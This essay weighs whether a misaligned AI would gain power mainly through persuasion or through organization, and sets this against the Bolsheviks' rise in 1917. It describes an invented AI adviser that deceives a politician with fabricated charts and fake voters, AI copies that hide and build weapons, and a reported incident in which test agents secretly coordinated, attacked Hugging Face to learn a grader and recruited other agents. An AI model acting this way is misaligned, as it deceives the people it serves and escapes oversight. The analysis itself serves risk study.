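An AI that wanted to win over a leader would probably act more like a trusted adviser than a salesman. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a busy politician whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right. Once, the politician ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI warns that a longtime human aide is secretly working against the politician. Over the next month, the chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes charts of his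 bad advice, and voters send angry emails about an issue he said to ignore. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find. The charts are fabricated and some of the voters do not exist, but the politician has no more reason to doubt this warning than the many surprising ones that turned out to be true.

"Organization or Persuasion" argues that people believe what they have an incentive to believe, and that officials will have a strong incentive to believe a very capable adviser, because those who check everything will work more slowly than colleagues who don't. A powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dismissing a loyal aide, but could not convince them that one plus one is three. Access to officials seems unlikely to be the obstacle, at least in the United States, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced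 in January 2026 that the AI model Grok would join Google's on the Pentagon's network.

The story is invented, and it gives the AI every advantage. But the politician in it never faces a request that feels like treason, so it at least shows why the common reply that nobody could talk *me* into treason doesn't answer the argument.

### What might hold a persuasive AI back

Persuasion may have a fairly low ceiling. *levels of superpersuasion* sorts imaginable AI persuaders into five levels, from one worse than a reasonably good salesman to one that can make your arm move by playing a noise. It argues that anything beyond the equivalent of history's most charismatic leaders, talking to very many people and adjusting the message to each, would be surprising. Much of what looks like persuasion between humans is exchange. An employer can offer money and a car dealer a ride in a nice car, while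 an AI starts with neither. Great intelligence does not overcome every handicap, just as a superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces.

Even under that ceiling, an AI as compelling as the most charismatic politicians, holding a million conversations at once, would be unlike anything people have dealt with before. Tailoring the message to each person may not add much, and the author suspects that about a hundred types of listener would cover most of the differences. Volume may matter more. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes a study in which AI had a 4.1 pp lead over coached elite debaters, but the lead disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a human. An AI organizer would have the same speed and number of copies, though, so this advantage doesn't favor persuasion over organization.

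Evolution gives another reason for doubt. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* pointed out that persuading others has long helped people to have children, so human minds may already be very good at it, unlike mathematics. People presumably evolved to resist persuasion too, because those who believed every flatterer would have done badly. The reader was unsure, since AI systems already write good arguments for the US Supreme Court and persuasive comments on a forum where people invite others to change their views. Another reader replied that such a forum attracts people who expect reasoned debate, and that Charles Manson built his cult with drugs and power games.

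I find neither example decisive, and the stronger reply concerns what people evolved to resist.

People have practice with human flatterers, who get tired, forget what they said last month and have only one chance to make a first impression. An AI could remember every conversation, and might rehearse its arguments on a simulation of the listener before using them on the real person.

Other people will have persuasive AIs as well. One reader expects this to spread power more evenly, because many more people could compete for influence. That depends on the AIs actually working for different people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a rival AI might not expose a lie, because the two systems might collude or the rival might never see the conversation. Even if two trusted advisers disagreed openly, an official could end up confused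 or loyal to one of them.

The friend in the original debate relied mostly on society's ability to adapt, arguing that an intruder can take over a computer in a minute, whereas people notice strange events and push back. The author replies that this resistance has failed before, when a political genius appeared during a crisis. Who is right probably depends on speed. Listeners probably became warier of radio propaganda over time, but Kokotajlo mentions the suggestion that radio had already helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. An AI that learned from millions of conversations a day would adjust faster than any propaganda ministry could, and the public would have to notice the manipulation before starting to adapt.

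The people around a persuaded leader may also resist. *levels of superpersuasion* gives the example of Rasputin, who gained great influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, largely because they believed he could heal their son. Stronger-willed people saw what was happening and murdered him. A chief executive's board or a general's fellow officers might step in too, though less violently. Supporters of the persuasion view can reply that an AI would have many copies and could work on the board too, as it worked on the chief of staff in the story of the politician. But it would then need organization to win over a dozen people in a sensible order without letting them compare notes too early.

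### Who gets the credit for a captured leader?

An AI that convinces a general is using persuasion. Building the army that follows the general took organization, but other people did that work long before the AI arrived. Whether persuasion is the AI's main source of power here depends on how much persuasive and organizational ability would each add.

Suppose the AI's chance of taking over through a leader is the chance of winning the leader over, multiplied by the chance that the leader's organization then delivers what the AI needs. To use invented numbers, superhuman skill at organizing raises the chance that the organization delivers from 10% to 20%. Superhuman persuasion raises the chance of winning over a wary leader from 20% to 80%, and a trusting leader from 80% to 100%.

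| Leader | Chance of takeover at the start | With superhuman persuasion | With superhuman organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Trusting | 8% | 10% | 16% |

An AI would rely mainly on persuasion with the wary leader and on organization with the trusting one. This is a problem for *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, which says that winning over the head of an AI company would not be terribly hard. The easier persuading a leader is, the less an AI gains from being superhumanly good at it. The example of the politician's adviser raises the same difficulty, because the adviser's power came mostly from its record of good advice, and more eloquence would have added little.

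A supporter of the persuasion view could answer that the table understates persuasion, since superhuman persuasion would also work on the people below the leader. If it doubled their chance of delivering, the trusting leader's figure would rise to 20% and persuasion would be ahead again. Which skill matters more therefore depends on why a captured organization would fail the AI. Persuasion helps if officers refuse orders they think are wrong, but if they are willing and the fuel still arrives at the wrong base, the AI needs to be better at organizing.

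Some leaders might hand over control without any special persuasion. *levels of superpersuasion* suggests that an AI could gain a lot of power just by running a company or a government much better than people can. Altman told Cowen that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI as chief executive. An AI that got the job this way would control a whole company, with authority that the company's owners had given it on purpose.

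## The case that people would matter little

If a company's owners put an AI in charge, it would gain power without having to win anyone over in secret. If it could also replace the staff, it would hardly need people. Some writers who argue that people would matter little expect AIs to outnumber us, others expect machines to take over work that soldiers and officials can refuse to do, and others expect institutions to hand over control without any plot.

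### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers, without superhuman intelligence or persuasion. Karnofsky imagines AIs about as capable as skilled people who work remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. If training used as much computing power as running one copy for 300 million years, the same machines could then run 300 million copies for a year. Assuming the first such system would arrive around 2036, Karnofsky estimated that there could be several hundred million copies. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, so there might soon be billions of them.

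People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would first need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent property for them, which would look like anyone else's property to the authorities. But the copies might also pretend to work for the company that owned their servers while pursuing their own plans, or defend some territory with military drones they already operated. Human allies are therefore only one option, and a few might be enough. Once safe, the copies would build weapons and robots until they could defeat everyone else.

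That last step is the weakest part of the argument, because extra copies speed up thinking more than building. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out, and another hundred million engineers working remotely would probably not have cut that to a few months. New weapons need factories, materials and tests. Until the AIs had robots to do this work, they would have many managers and very few manual workers, which is roughly the situation that the organization view describes.

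### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Someone who seizes a country normally needs many people to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need. A head of state, or the leaders of an AI company, could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to them, perhaps secretly.

Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A government that treats these people or their families too badly risks a coup, and individual officers can refuse an order to shoot. Automated forces would weaken both checks on the government.

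*AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people who seize power, but a misaligned AI could also benefit if a leader replaced the army with machines. The leader would have to trust the AI that ran them, and would have dismissed most of the people who could have stopped the AI.

This argument keeps most of the organization view, since somebody still has to coordinate the work, but it replaces the recruits with AI agents. In the earlier example of 1,296 workers, each supervised by a copy of the AI, 76% of the AI's intentions reached the work. If AI agents as faithful as the copies replaced the workers too, the figure would rise to about 90%. The agents would also have no friends to tell about the plan. Organization has so far meant directing people, so strictly this would not count. But directing AI agents takes much the same skill, and supporters of the organization view could fairly claim that the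 case supports them. The argument weakens the persuasion view more, because obedient agents would not need to be persuaded.

But the machines have to be in place first. An army that automates spends years buying and testing equipment, and people decide at each stage how much control to give up. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to push people toward giving up more, because a country that kept relying on human soldiers might fall behind its rivals. If so, an AI would not have to persuade anyone to hand over control.

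### Authority given away

Kulveit and colleagues mostly worry about a slower process in which no AI needs to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US national income goes to labor, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue, where rulers depend less on their citizens' taxes and citizens tend to have less say.

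Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers and 20% from AI companies. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If the shares were reversed, the government could wait for the strikers to run out of money.

People could lose their influence through a series of steps that each look sensible. A company that supervises its AI closely loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry finds that AI drafts regulations faster than its lawyers. Eventually politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. People might still vote and might even be rich, but they would have little say in where their society was going. In a worse outcome, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

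If this is right, a misaligned AI could gain power by doing its job well and waiting, and better persuasion or organization would add almost nothing to its chances. People might notice and stop the process, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that gained from automation would spend some of their profits on influencing politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could make protest less effective.

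In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in scenarios like this one, one harm leads to another with hardly any resistance. Real societies contain organized groups with opposing interests, and people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Workers who expected to lose their bargaining power within ten years would have a good reason to strike now.

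I think Jedlička is right that a quiet decline is unlikely, but opposition could make things worse, because a government that feared unrest might automate its police sooner. Serious opposition would also make persuasion and organization matter again, because an AI that wanted the process to continue would have to win the opponents over, divide them or defeat them.

### AI agents without a manager

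Large numbers of AIs are useful to a takeover only if they can work together. In July 2026, some did so without permission. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators, including Ajeya Cotra. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly because they hoped to learn how the test was graded.

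One agent soon took on much of a manager's role, though no one had appointed a manager. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the message board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced to this agent. Other agents coordinated their own projects, so the agents formed a loose network with several busy hubs.

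The agents also developed rules. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposed step. When a file disappeared and its owner stopped answering, another agent looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored a backup after nobody objected. But the rules did not always work. One agent allowed about forty seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a riskier plan. Another found its work overwritten even though it had asked others to hold off.

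The agents even did some recruiting. The main coordinator told certain agents to find others that had nearly used up their budgets and talk them into experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One agreed at first, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it tried to delay, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the results would help hundreds of others. It seems to have given in. This persuasion was fairly ordinary, and it worked on agents already inclined to help each other.

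This would be a good result for a human organizer working with 1,200 strangers for five days. But by the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader, which most of them were looking for. They had also put a lot of work into getting around a check that OpenAI had never switched on, because they had inferred from a paper about the test that it existed and the belief had spread. METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. On July 12, many agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, and activity then dropped sharply. A population of AIs that can lose its leaders this way is still far from controlling anything.

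### Work that nobody owns

Teams with a manager have problems too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, they had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating one patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching 27 cases costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient, even if the program never treats anyone by mistake.

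The teams tended to save money by giving patients worse care, and using a more capable model did not reliably make a team better. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models tested, about 3 percentage points.

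In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams across all the models. The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a shared problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem once they discovered it. After a statistical adjustment for these three behaviors, the difference was only 4 points. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

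Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Together, these two changes raised the team's score on the sepsis task by about 32 percentage points.

The study used only Anthropic's models, and the teams' lower safety scores came with lower costs. Still, a group of misaligned AIs might have similar trouble with any shared goal, such as staying hidden. One agent might notice a suspicious invoice and ignore it because invoices were not its job. Any competent manager might think of the remedy, which suggests that skill at organizing would still matter in a takeover without people.

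### Would the AIs be on one side?

The hundreds of millions of AI copies Karnofsky describes are a threat only if they act together. Different companies train different systems, and copies of the same model can behave differently once customers adapt them. A single country or company rarely holds most of the power. Even an AI that could take over might do better by trading within the law, because wars are expensive and it could lose. If AIs become better at cooperating only gradually, people should see small conspiracies before large ones.

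The July incident was a small conspiracy, and people saw it. It also shows how quickly AI agents can start working together. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents on the message board during the attack joined in. But they all belonged to one developer's experiment, one unreleased model played the main part, and they were all trying to pass the same test. AIs that worked for rival companies and had different goals would have much less in common.

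AIs with conflicting goals could still agree on an arrangement that left people out, much as European powers fought each other for centuries and still divided most of Africa among themselves. A misaligned AI might also expect researchers to learn how to correct systems like it, which would give it a reason to act soon instead of accumulating wealth slowly.

If the AIs did compete, people might matter more for a while. Each side would want human allies with property, votes or weapons, and would have to persuade or organize them before its rivals did.

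### How long AIs will need people

All of these arguments become stronger once AIs can keep themselves running. Cotra's and Lee's central forecasts for this are at least forty years apart, and they disagree about what is holding it back. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she suspects these robots aren't very useful mainly because the AI that controls them isn't good enough yet. Lee gives AIs less than a 10% chance of reaching this point within twenty years, and a 10 or 20% chance of never reaching it. He thinks robot hands are still far worse than human ones, and that a robot isn't much use if its elbow motor wears out after a week. Six years ago he saw sidewalk delivery robots that worked well, and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots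 still aren't everywhere.

If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so ten years of doubling might be enough if the robots worked well and lasted. On Lee's figure of tens of millions of people, it would take somewhat longer even at that pace. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that very capable AIs could do without robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

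Maintenance may be harder to automate than production. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Repairs are also scattered around the world, so if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be there.

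Legal authority does not depend on robots in the same way. Today a person or a company has to own the building and sign the lease, however capable the AI inside it is. Governments could change this with a new law, or people could get used to signing whatever an AI put in front of them. An AI might therefore control a great deal of property before it could repair a power line. It is also possible that robots would do nearly all the work while every deed was still in a human name. Those deeds would protect people only as long as somebody could enforce them.

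Lee thinks his imagined society of people with earpieces would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do at a reasonable cost. During that time, persuasion and organization would matter a great deal. Cotra expects less of a delay. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. An AI might wait until it no longer needed people, but developers replace their models often, so it might not still be running by then.

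## Did discipline or message win Russia in 1917?

Supporters of the organization view usually begin with the Bolsheviks. In February 1917 they were a persecuted group with perhaps 15,000 members. At the end of October they took over Petrograd, the capital, and in January 1918 they closed an elected parliament in which their opponents had a majority. If they won through discipline, a small organization can beat much larger rivals. But if they won by promising what millions of people already wanted, their success is less relevant to an AI that has nothing popular to promise.

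The American historian Alexander Rabinowitch describes the older explanations in Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017). Soviet historians wrote of a popular uprising under a highly disciplined party that Lenin directed brilliantly. Western historians most often wrote of a coup by a small band of conspirators with German money and little public support. Both versions credit the party with tight discipline, and Rabinowitch, who has spent most of a lifetime studying Petrograd in these years, thinks both are wrong about that. (Russia's calendar ran 13 days behind the Western one, and historians usually keep the Russian dates.)

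### Lenin against his own party

The monarchy fell in February without much help from the Bolsheviks. Bliese, in *Vladimir Ilyich Lenin's Theory of Persuasion as a Revolutionary Strategy*, blames its fall on military disasters, a ruined economy and lost respect for the court. A Provisional Government, at first mostly liberal, promised to hold office until the country could elect a Constituent Assembly to design a permanent system of government. Workers and soldiers also elected councils, called soviets. Moderate socialists led most of the soviets at first, and some joined the government in the spring.

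Lenin returned from exile in April and, in his April Theses, told the Bolsheviks to oppose the new government and prepare for a second revolution. According to Bliese, all the party's leaders in Russia disagreed with him about the war and the government, and he converted every one of them within weeks. The conference records that Rabinowitch studied suggest he was less successful. Four of the nine people the party elected to its Central Committee at the end of April were still moderates. One of them, Lev Kamenev, thought Russia was far too backward for a socialist revolution. Even so, Lenin had changed the party's course by arguing with its leaders, which supports the persuasion view.

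The party's public message was simpler than its theory. It promised peace, land and bread, and called for "All Power to the Soviets". Lenin distinguished propaganda, which was for an educated few, from agitation, which gave a mass audience one idea and a vivid illustration of it. Most soldiers already wanted peace and most peasants already wanted land, but the Bolsheviks had to convince them that the government would never deliver these things and that the soviets would. Much of their agitation was therefore mobilization, with fairly modest persuasion about whom to trust.

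### The July Days

In June the party looked quite disciplined. *Russian Social Democratic Labour Party (Bolshevik) as a Means of Social Mobility* (Shishkin, 2016) describes how the Central Committee called a demonstration for 10 June and then held its own supporters back. About a week later, some 400,000 people turned out under Bolshevik banners at a march the soviet leadership had called.

Three weeks after that first success, armed soldiers and workers came out against the government in what became known as the July Days. Most of the Central Committee did not want this. Lenin feared that the peasants and the soldiers at the front would oppose an uprising so early. But the Bolshevik Military Organization, which worked among the troops, encouraged it. Its newspaper, *Soldatskaia Pravda*, had been growing more militant than the party's main paper. The rising failed. The authorities accused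 Lenin of being a German agent, he went into hiding, and many other leaders went to jail.

July shows the harm done by weak discipline more clearly than any other episode of the year. The message had stirred up the garrison more than the leaders wanted, and they could not control how their own people acted on it. With July in mind, Rabinowitch began studying the October Revolution expecting to find that the party had recovered by becoming more like the centralized body of Lenin's theory, but he found that it had stayed about as loose as before.

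### Kerensky's speeches

The government had the most celebrated speaker in Russia, Alexander Kerensky, a socialist lawyer who became war minister in the spring and prime minister in July. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes a "Kerenskii cult" in which audiences threw flowers at his feet and soldiers lifted him onto their shoulders. In June he toured the south-western front to prepare the army for an attack. *Kerensky at the Front*, a correspondent's report in Papers Past, describes him and General Brusilov addressing some hundreds of thousands of soldiers in one day, over several meetings, and leaving them wildly enthusiastic. One regiment paraded for him with red flags that read "Down with the war".

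*Alexei Brusilov on the Start of the Kerenski Offensive, 1 July 1917* records that the Russian army took 10,000 prisoners on the first day but soon faltered because of poor morale and supply problems. The failure strengthened antiwar feeling among the troops, according to The Russian Reader's *Why the Bolsheviks Won*. It also hurt Kerensky. Kolonitskii (2020), in *Images of A.F. Kerensky and the Political Struggle in 1917*, finds that propagandists on both the left and the right portrayed him as a traitor.

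Kerensky is probably the best evidence from 1917 that persuasion alone does not last. His listeners' enthusiasm seems to have been sincere, but it faded once he had left for the next regiment and the shells were late. Still, he was asking exhausted men to risk death while the Bolsheviks offered to send them home, and a mediocre speaker with the Bolshevik message might have beaten a brilliant one with his. He also had only an hour or so with each crowd, a limit that would not apply to an AI that talked to every soldier every evening. The AI would still have needed people to deliver the shells.

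### Kornilov's coup and the letters nobody obeyed

After July, Lenin gave up on the soviets because moderate socialists still ran them. He wanted to drop the slogan about soviet power, shift the party's work to factory committees and prepare its own uprising. Party leaders in Petrograd resisted. They knew how attached workers and soldiers were to their soviets, and many of the leaders were too. In August a party congress formally withdrew the slogan after a fierce debate, but told members to keep working in the soviets.

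At the end of August, General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander in chief, attempted a right-wing coup. Bolsheviks in the soviets helped gather the forces that stopped him. The party became much more popular, quietly revived its old slogan, and won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet.

Circumstance mattered most here, since no Bolshevik planned Kornilov's coup and it discredited the coalition more than months of leaflets had. But the party could take advantage of the coup only because it had members in the soviets, and they were there partly because their comrades had resisted Lenin in July.

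In mid-September Lenin, hiding in Finland, wrote two letters demanding that the party overthrow the government at once. The members of the Central Committee in Petrograd ignored them. Rabinowitch has repeatedly concluded that an attempt in September would have ended in a worse defeat than July's. This can't be tested, but his reasons are good. The committee members, unlike Lenin, were in the city, and they knew that most workers and soldiers wanted a government of several socialist parties.

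In the earlier example of a hierarchy, all control loss counted as waste, but in September some control loss may have saved the Bolsheviks. A more obedient party would have carried out Lenin's bad ideas as efficiently as his good ones.

### How the garrison changed hands

On 10 October Lenin came to a secret meeting of the Central Committee and argued for an armed uprising. Ten of the twelve people present voted for it. Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev voted against, and the next day they circulated a long letter explaining why. Kamenev then made the disagreement public in a non-party newspaper. Lenin demanded that the party expel both men, but it refused. It is hard to imagine a strict vanguard party keeping a member who had done this a week before a revolution.

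For most of the two weeks after the vote, the party did little to prepare an uprising. Its leaders in Petrograd looked into the idea seriously and concluded that they were not ready for a military operation, and that few workers or soldiers would answer a call to rise before the national Congress of Soviets, due to open on 25 October. An attack in the party's own name might also cost them their allies and bring troops down from the northern front.

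So the Bolsheviks worked through the Petrograd Soviet instead. On 9 October it had set up a Military Revolutionary Committee to monitor the government's use of troops. The government had announced that it would send most of the Petrograd garrison to the front, which gave the soldiers a strong reason to listen to anyone who opposed the move. Between 21 and 24 October the Bolshevik-dominated committee took control of most of the units in the city and described each step as a defense of the soviets. Leon Trotsky, the party's best speaker, addressed huge rallies. Early on 24 October Kerensky tried to curb the left, and the committee's countermeasures left his ministers isolated in the Winter Palace.

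Lenin pressed for an open attack before dawn on 25 October, and by the following night the struggle was over. Rabinowitch points out that the government had already lost the garrison when Lenin got the assault he had been demanding for more than a month. All three causes contributed to that loss. The committee gave the soldiers somebody to take orders from, the talk of defense made those orders acceptable, and the government gave them a grievance.

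Lenin's intervention did change who governed afterwards. The delegates arriving for the congress favored a coalition of socialist parties so strongly that Rabinowitch thinks one was almost certain. But the attack ruined the mood for cooperation. Even the left wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries, the Bolsheviks' closest allies, refused at first to join the new government, so the Bolsheviks formed it alone. Broad support, an opportunity and a useful committee brought down Kerensky, but one-party rule owed much more to Lenin's determination and his decision to act a day early.

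### Was the party still small?

Nobody kept reliable membership lists in 1917. Shishkin compares the competing estimates and explains which ones he trusts.

| Time in 1917 | Range of main estimates | Shishkin's figure |
|---|---|---|
| February | 10,000–23,600 | 15,200 |
| End of April | 40,000–100,000 | 70,000 |
| Party congress, July–August | 177,000–240,000 | 177,000 |
| End of October | 350,000–400,000 | 350,000 |

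Some older Soviet publications give a February figure as high as 45,000. The highest October figure comes from Yakov Sverdlov, a Central Committee member, and even the official Soviet histories used a lower one. Whichever figures are right, the party was no longer small by October. By Shishkin's figures, it had grown 23-fold in eight months, so fewer than one member in twenty had belonged before the February Revolution.

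Few of the newcomers went through anything like the training Lenin had described in 1902. Applicants were supposed to have recommendations from two members, and The Russian Reader credits this rule with holding the party together. Shishkin, who calls indiscipline the party's Achilles' heel, gives more specific evidence that local branches barely applied it. Early in the year, some branches enrolled whole lists of people at once. Supporting the slogans was enough to get in. In mid-October, some of the best party workers in one Petrograd district admitted that they could not explain how they differed from the Socialist Revolutionaries.

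The disciplined-party reading has some support, because veterans still had a large role in running the party. Former professional revolutionaries formed the core of most regional and big-city committees, often as paid staff, and the Central Committee sent experienced people to weaker branches. In other organizations, including the soviets, Bolshevik members formed groups that promoted the party's line and one another's careers. At the first national soviet congress in June, the Bolsheviks had 105 of 1,090 delegates and still placed 35 people on its central executive. But the committees changed quickly. Members held new elections for the Petrograd committee several times between March and November, so its leaders regularly needed the votes of the people they instructed.

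The party was still tiny compared with the country. Its 350,000 members were roughly 0.4% of the about 85 million people who could vote in the autumn of 1917. It is therefore fair to call the party "small" when arguing that a small minority can take over a state, but the word is misleading if it implies that a few trained conspirators did it.

### The larger rival

The Socialist Revolutionaries were probably a much larger party than the Bolsheviks. Badcock (2000), in *Support for the Socialist Revolutionary Party during 1917*, tentatively estimates that they had a million members, as other historians do. Shishkin says the Bolsheviks had more members than any other party by October, but gives no count of their rivals. The dispute may be partly about who counted as a member. One factory in Samara reportedly had at least 12,000 Socialist Revolutionaries, while the entire organization in Simbirsk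 had 70.

Police had wrecked both parties before the revolution, so they were similarly weak at the start of 1917. The Socialist Revolutionaries then grew faster than anyone could organize them. Badcock describes a questionnaire that party headquarters sent out in the spring to find out what branches existed and what they were doing. Only 123 of 426 regional bodies replied, and Petrograd's was not among them. Branches kept most of their money, and by one estimate only 3% of the center's funds came from the party organization and the rest came from bank loans.

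The party's loose discipline was partly a matter of principle. One of its newspapers printed an article that welcomed differences of opinion among members and quoted John Stuart Mill on the rights of a lone dissenter. Expulsion was the only real punishment the leaders had, and they hardly used it until the left wing broke away at the end of October. After the Bolsheviks took power, the party decided to boycott the country's democratic bodies. Badcock calls this a catastrophic mistake because it let the Bolsheviks tighten their shaky hold on the provinces without majority support there.

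The Socialist Revolutionaries had more members than the Bolsheviks and, as it turned out, more votes, but they lost to the party that was organized enough to act. Organization may not fully explain the outcome, though, because the parties also differed in policy. The Socialist Revolutionary leaders supported the Provisional Government and, with it, the war and the delay over land. By the summer, many of their own local activists had moved well to the left of them. Better discipline would have helped the leaders impose a policy that their supporters disliked, and the party might have split sooner.

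### An election lost and a parliament closed

The Bolsheviks let the election for the Constituent Assembly go ahead in November. Siegelbaum argues in *Constituent Assembly* that this gained them time, because many of their opponents took the new government for another temporary one. In the most complete counts, the Socialist Revolutionaries won about 17.3 million votes, or 38%, and 324 of 767 seats. The Bolsheviks won about 10.7 million, or 23%, and 183 seats. These counts lack votes from 11 of the 81 districts, and turnout estimates range from 55% to 64%.

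The Bolsheviks did far better in the places that mattered for holding power. Lenin (1919) put their share of the vote at 45% in Petrograd and 50% in Moscow. The army's vote varied widely from front to front.

| Front | Bolshevik votes | All votes | Bolshevik share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 653,400 | 976,000 | 67% |
| Northern | 480,000 | 780,000 | 62% |
| South-Western | 300,100 | 1,007,400 | 30% |
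| Romanian | 167,000 | 1,128,600 | 15% |
| Caucasian | 60,000 | 420,000 | 14% |

A later count puts the Bolshevik share on the Northern Front at 56% and hardly changes the figures for the other fronts. Lenin concluded that the armed forces were "half Bolshevik", but with his own estimate for the Baltic Fleet added, the share is about 40%, slightly below that of the Socialist Revolutionaries. However, the Bolsheviks had majorities on the two fronts closest to Petrograd and Moscow, so troops from there were unlikely to march on either city.

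Soldiers on every front were tired of the same war, and the party made all of them the same promises, so the message alone can't explain why four times as many voted Bolshevik in the west as in Romania. Distance probably explains much of this difference, because newspapers and speakers from the capitals reached the nearer fronts more easily. In the countryside, the two parties offered much the same land policy, and most peasants voted for the party they knew. But near towns and garrisons, where the Bolsheviks had campaigned, the peasant vote split fairly evenly. Even with a popular promise, the Bolsheviks seem to have needed people on the spot to spread it. The troops on different fronts may also have differed in ways that these totals don't show.

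Lenin attributed the victory to support from a large majority of workers and nearly half the army, and to overwhelming strength at the decisive places and times. He did not list party discipline separately, though he credited fifteen years of struggle with forging the workers' vanguard. He added that the victory would have been brief if the new government had not used its power to win over the peasants, which he claimed it did within hours by giving them land. His own figures make that timing doubtful, since most peasants voted for the Socialist Revolutionaries more than two weeks later. But there is evidence that such policies won some support. *Democratic Support for the Bolshevik Revolution*, by Markevich and Castaneda Dower, compares voting across districts and finds that workers backed the Bolsheviks and that voters rewarded the party for redistributive policies chosen to attract peasants.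 This was closer to a trade than to persuasion, and the party could offer it only after seizing the state.

The Assembly met on 5 January 1918 and refused to endorse Soviet rule. In theses written the month before, Lenin had argued that it did not represent the people, because the parties had drawn up their candidate lists before the October Revolution and most voters could not yet know what that revolution meant. He had a point about the lists, since the left wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries had broken away too late to run separately in most places, and where it did, it usually beat the right. A new election would have dealt with the problem, but the Bolsheviks dissolved the Assembly after a single session. Lenin drew both applause and cries of "Dictator" as he began a two-hour speech defending the decision, according to reports in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Newspapers on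 the Constituent Assembly*.

In this last episode, the Bolsheviks had failed to persuade most voters, who chose other parties, and armed men decided the outcome. The Socialist Revolutionaries had 17 million votes but no force in Petrograd ready to defend the result. This episode is the year's strongest support for the organization view, although by then the Bolsheviks also had a government, a treasury and much of an army.

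### Does internal debate explain the victory?

In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), Rabinowitch argued that the party won because its promises were popular, because its rivals would not make the same promises, and because it was tolerant, decentralized and open to mass membership. Its leaders kept hearing what workers and soldiers would accept, and adjusted. In a 2010 lecture he added that the party became authoritarian afterwards, through a year of emergencies in which the Bolsheviks worried mainly about survival. If he is right, people who explain 1917 by iron discipline are mistaking a result of the victory for its cause.

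The political scientist Adam Ulam reviewed the book a few months later in *Pursuing an Elusive Freedom* and accepted most of its facts. He agreed that the Bolsheviks of 1917 argued and improvised constantly, but answered that "disagreement is not democracy". Nobody asked the new members whether they wanted an uprising, and Ulam doubted that even everyone on the Central Committee knew about the German money. His main objection was that the quarrels did not explain the victory, since the Mensheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries were more democratic than the Bolsheviks and both lost. Ulam thought the party's unruliness made Lenin's personal role look larger, because somebody had to drag it toward power.

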